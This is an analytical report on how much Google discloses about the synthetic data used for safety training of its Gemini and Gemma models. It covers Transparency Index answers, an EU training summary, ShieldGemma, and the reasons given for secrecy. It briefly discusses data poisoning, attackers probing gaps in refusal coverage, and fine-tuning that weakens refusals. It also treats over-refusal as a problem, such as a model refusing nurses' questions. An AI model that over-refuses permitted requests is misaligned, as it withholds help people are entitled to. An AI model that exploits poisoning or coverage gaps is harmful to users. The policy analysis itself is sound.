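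The later models probably did not learn from the same data as the earlier ones. Google DeepMind reports that 3.5 Flash broke policy less often than Gemini 3 Flash, by 3.9 percentage points on text and 2.6 points across languages, and scored 8.9 points higher for the tone of its refusals. A change of that size in how a model refuses probably reflects new post-training data, new rewards or both. The robotics card also mentions "Gemini 3.5 training datasets", which suggests that these are distinct from the Gemini 3 data. A reference to the older card therefore leaves out the part of the training that probably best explains the difference between the models.

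For its fourth generation, Google has added a much longer document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Most of it deals with severe risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The section on model training starts on page 8 and ends by page 9, while the assessment of severe risks runs from page 13 to past page 90. Google's safety documents are becoming longer, but the added pages mainly cover testing and safeguards.

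### What Google told the Transparency Index

Google has disclosed more about synthetic data when asked directly. For example, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) questioned Google for its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. For the December 2025 edition, CRFM asked many questions about each company's main model and awarded one point or none for each answer. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* contains Google's answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasons for each score.

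Google earned a point on five of the first 20 questions, which are about data. Two of those five concern synthetic data. When asked for its main sources of synthetic data, Google answered that it used previous and current models from the Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families for both training and evaluation. Stanford CRFM gave the point because Google had at least named the model families. The technical report identifies Gemini only as the attacker and judge in red teaming, while this answer covers synthetic data in general.

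When next asked what the synthetic data was for, Google repeated the safety-training passage of its technical report nearly word for word. Google presumably makes synthetic data for coding and mathematics too, but it described only safety. The answer calls the prompts for reward modelling and reinforcement learning "synthetic", which the report only implies.

Stanford CRFM judged that Google had clearly stated the purposes and awarded the point, which seems generous. CRFM's own example of a good answer matches each model to a purpose, with one model writing instruction-tuning data and another writing candidate responses for people to choose between. Google lists the purposes in one answer and the model families in another without connecting them, so a reader can't tell whether Gemini 1.5 Pro or an early version of 2.5 Flash revised the safe answers.

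Google scored zero for disclosing the size of its data, the languages in it, and the techniques used to filter it. It also declined to name its sources of human-written data. It described general principles for instructing data workers, such as providing verified instructions and training materials, but not the instructions themselves. Outsiders would need the rating instructions to know whether Gemini's preference ratings might favour evasive answers, as Bai and colleagues' older ratings did.

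Another question was about how Google acquires data, with generation by models among the options. Google began its answer with "for example", followed by the sentence about post-training from its 2.5 Pro card. Stanford CRFM gave it no point because the list might be incomplete. Google's answers about synthetic data in the same submission show that the list was incomplete.

### The European summary for Gemma 4

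The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 31 July, covers the Gemma 4 family. In it, Google lists the Gemini 3 family as the available models that generated synthetic data. It adds that it may also use fine-tuned versions of internal models, as well as models too specialised to count as general-purpose.

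The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, which came out the same month, doesn't identify the model that generated the synthetic data. The summary makes it more likely that the Gemini 3 models wrote at least some of the answers Gemma 4 learned from. It doesn't prove that they wrote safety answers, because Google gives neither the purpose nor the amount of the synthetic data. For example, the Gemini models might have written programming exercises while a specialised internal model wrote the refusals.

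"Gemini 3 family" is also a broad term. Google's (2026) summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family covers Gemini 3 Pro, 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash, among others. These models differ in size and in how they refuse requests. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out in May, a month after the first Gemma 4 models, so it was probably not the source of those models' data.

The summary still helps outside researchers by naming Gemini 3, because they would otherwise have to guess which models to compare with Gemma 4. The Gemini 3 models are available to the public, so a researcher could send them, Gemma 4 and an unrelated model a few hundred harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. If Gemma 4 refused the same questions as Gemini 3 in similar words, while the unrelated model refused different ones, that would be evidence that Gemma 4 had learned its refusals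 from Gemini 3. The evidence would be indirect, since two models can also resemble each other because the same company wrote their policies.

The details are missing partly because of the form's design. Its section on synthetic data covers whether the developer used any, what type it was and which models generated it, but not what it was for or how much was used. Google could have added this information in the space for additional comments, but left it blank.

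Google answered another question on the form loosely. Asked for the latest date on which it collected training data, Google gave Gemma 4's knowledge cut-off, January 2025. Gemini 3 Pro has the same cut-off, according to its model card, and Google released that model in November 2025. If Gemini 3 models wrote some of Gemma 4's data, they almost certainly did so after January 2025. Google appears to have given the date for its web data and ignored the synthetic data.

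The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin assessed Google's Gemma 4 summary on 4 August 2026. The lab scores each part of the form for transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and usefulness (accessibility and comprehensibility). The summary received 59.54% for transparency and 53.6% for usefulness, each a grade C. The lab took off points mainly for general descriptions where the form requires specifics. For instance, Google wrote that its large public datasets came from educational, government, legal and research sectors instead of listing them.

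The section on synthetic and other data received a transparency score of 78.18%, the highest of the five sections on data sources and far above the 6.92% for public datasets. The lab gave it full marks for completeness but zero for comprehensibility. The published notes don't explain the zero, and the score also covers "other" data, so the vague answer about synthetic data may not be the only cause. But both marks are consistent with what Google wrote, since it filled in the fields without making clear what the synthetic data taught the model.

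The lab also found that the Gemma 4 summary differed only minimally from the one for the Gemini 3 Pro family. This suggests that Google reused much of the text, as it has done with the model cards, though some overlap is natural for related models.

### A fuller account from ShieldGemma

Google described synthetic safety data in much more detail in *ShieldGemma*. The paper names the generator, gives the size of each part of the dataset, and describes how the team selected examples and had people label them. Readers can calculate from its figures that only about 11% of the pool was selected. An account this detailed would fill every column of the comparison table except the last and let outsiders spot problems, such as the generated data being all in English.

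ShieldGemma is a limited precedent for Gemini, because a classifier is less valuable to competitors than a leading chatbot. The ShieldGemma team could also describe its training data by policy category, because the data consists of examples of violations, whereas a chatbot's safe answers reflect many judgements about tone and helpfulness. These differences might justify giving less detail about Gemini, but they don't obviously justify leaving out the number of examples.

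### Reasons for secrecy

Google's main stated reason for withholding details is security. In its answers to Stanford CRFM, it argued that detailed reports on training datasets could give attackers a "roadmap" for reconstructing, inferring or manipulating the data. It singled out data poisoning, in which someone plants material where a developer is likely to collect it, so that the model learns something harmful.

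Poisoning is a reasonable concern for web data, because an attacker who knew which sites Google collected, and when, could edit them in advance. The risk of poisoning is a weaker reason for secrecy about requests and answers that Google's own models write, because an outsider can't easily insert examples into them. Public material can still get in through prompt collections, such as the one the team used for Gemma 2, or through news stories used as seeds for red teaming. Google could withhold those sources and still disclose how many answers a model wrote.

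A more relevant danger is that attackers could use published details to look for gaps. If Google published the number of training prompts for every combination of harm type, use case and language, someone who wanted dangerous advice could start with the combinations that have three prompts instead of 240. Attackers can already find weak spots by trial and error, but a published list would save them much of the work. The full text of a Critic's rubric could similarly help them find harmful answers that the rubric doesn't cover. Google has good reason to keep that kind of detail private.

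Google's other stated reason for withholding details is competition. It told Stanford CRFM that figures on computing power, combined with the parameter count and a summary of the training data, could give rivals an idea of its approach. It also declined to give the cost of building the model, saying this could reveal its research investments and product plans. Google didn't make this argument about safety data specifically, but it would apply there too, because competitors would like a recipe that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use by reducing over-refusal without increasing violations.

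The Gemini Team's revision recipe draws on Constitutional AI, which Anthropic, a competitor, had described in detail. Google would have had less to build on if Anthropic had released only a sentence about "paired instructions and responses".

Another possible reason is that the recipes change quickly. Google doesn't offer this as a justification, but it told Stanford CRFM that it typically refines the process from one model to the next. A detailed description could be out of date within months, and writing one for each of the 16 Gemini entries dated 2026 would take a lot of work. A short list of changes would take less. For example, since Gemini 3.5 Flash's tone score had risen so much, Google could have added a line to the model's card on whether it had rewritten the example refusals.

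### Reasons for more detail

Much of the public criticism of Google has been about missing safety tests rather than how it describes its data. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that responsible research means being transparent about what a system can do, and that nobody would release a car or a plane first and investigate its safety later. Bankston argued that if companies keep failing to honour voluntary commitments, lawmakers will have to impose clear transparency requirements. Neither was discussing synthetic data, but the Gemma 4 summary gives Bankston's argument some support. In that summary, Google answered a legal form's question about which models had generated the data, and the technical report doesn't include this information.

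Stanford CRFM asks developers to describe their data well enough for others to replicate it, and to report sizes to only one significant figure. A hypothetical disclosure for a Gemini model might read: "Fine-tuned Gemini 3 models wrote about 200,000 of our 300,000 safety prompts and drafted 90% of the answers. People read one answer in ten. Removing the synthetic answers doubled the violation rate in our tests and halved needless refusals." This would reveal no prompt, rubric or gap in coverage, yet readers would learn more about the data from it than from all the Gemini 3 cards discussed above.

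Developers who download Gemma have a particularly strong claim to details about the safety data. They may train the model further, and in experiments on Gemma 2, training on even ordinary instruction data could weaken its refusals. A hospital adapting Gemma 4 for its staff would benefit from knowing whether the safety data included legitimate medical questions that sound dangerous. If it didn't, the hospital could add some to its own training data before the model refused nurses' questions.

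The security argument is also weaker for an open model. Anyone with the weights can test Gemma as often as they like without Google noticing, and can train away much of its caution. Keeping the safety data secret does little to stop them. Google might object that describing Gemma's data would reveal something about Gemini, since Gemini models help make it. That is a fair reason not to publish the full recipe, but Google has already disclosed that Gemini models are involved.

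Nolan and Kahn report that the Seoul commitments let companies withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or expose commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". By that standard, Google should probably keep its prompts and rubrics private, but it has a weak case for withholding totals, the names of generators and the share of answers that people checked. Ablation results would help other developers and be of little use to someone seeking weapon instructions, although a rival might learn from them.

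The same commitments call for companies to share the more sensitive information with their home governments, in Google's case the United States. An independent reviewer could also examine a sample of the data without making it public. With a few thousand of the prompts and answers, the reviewer could check how many answers are needless refusals, whether the Japanese prompts read as if a Japanese speaker wrote them, and how many harmful requests are mislabeled. When Stanford CRFM asked whether any outside party had direct access to the data used to build Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google declined to answer, again for security reasons.
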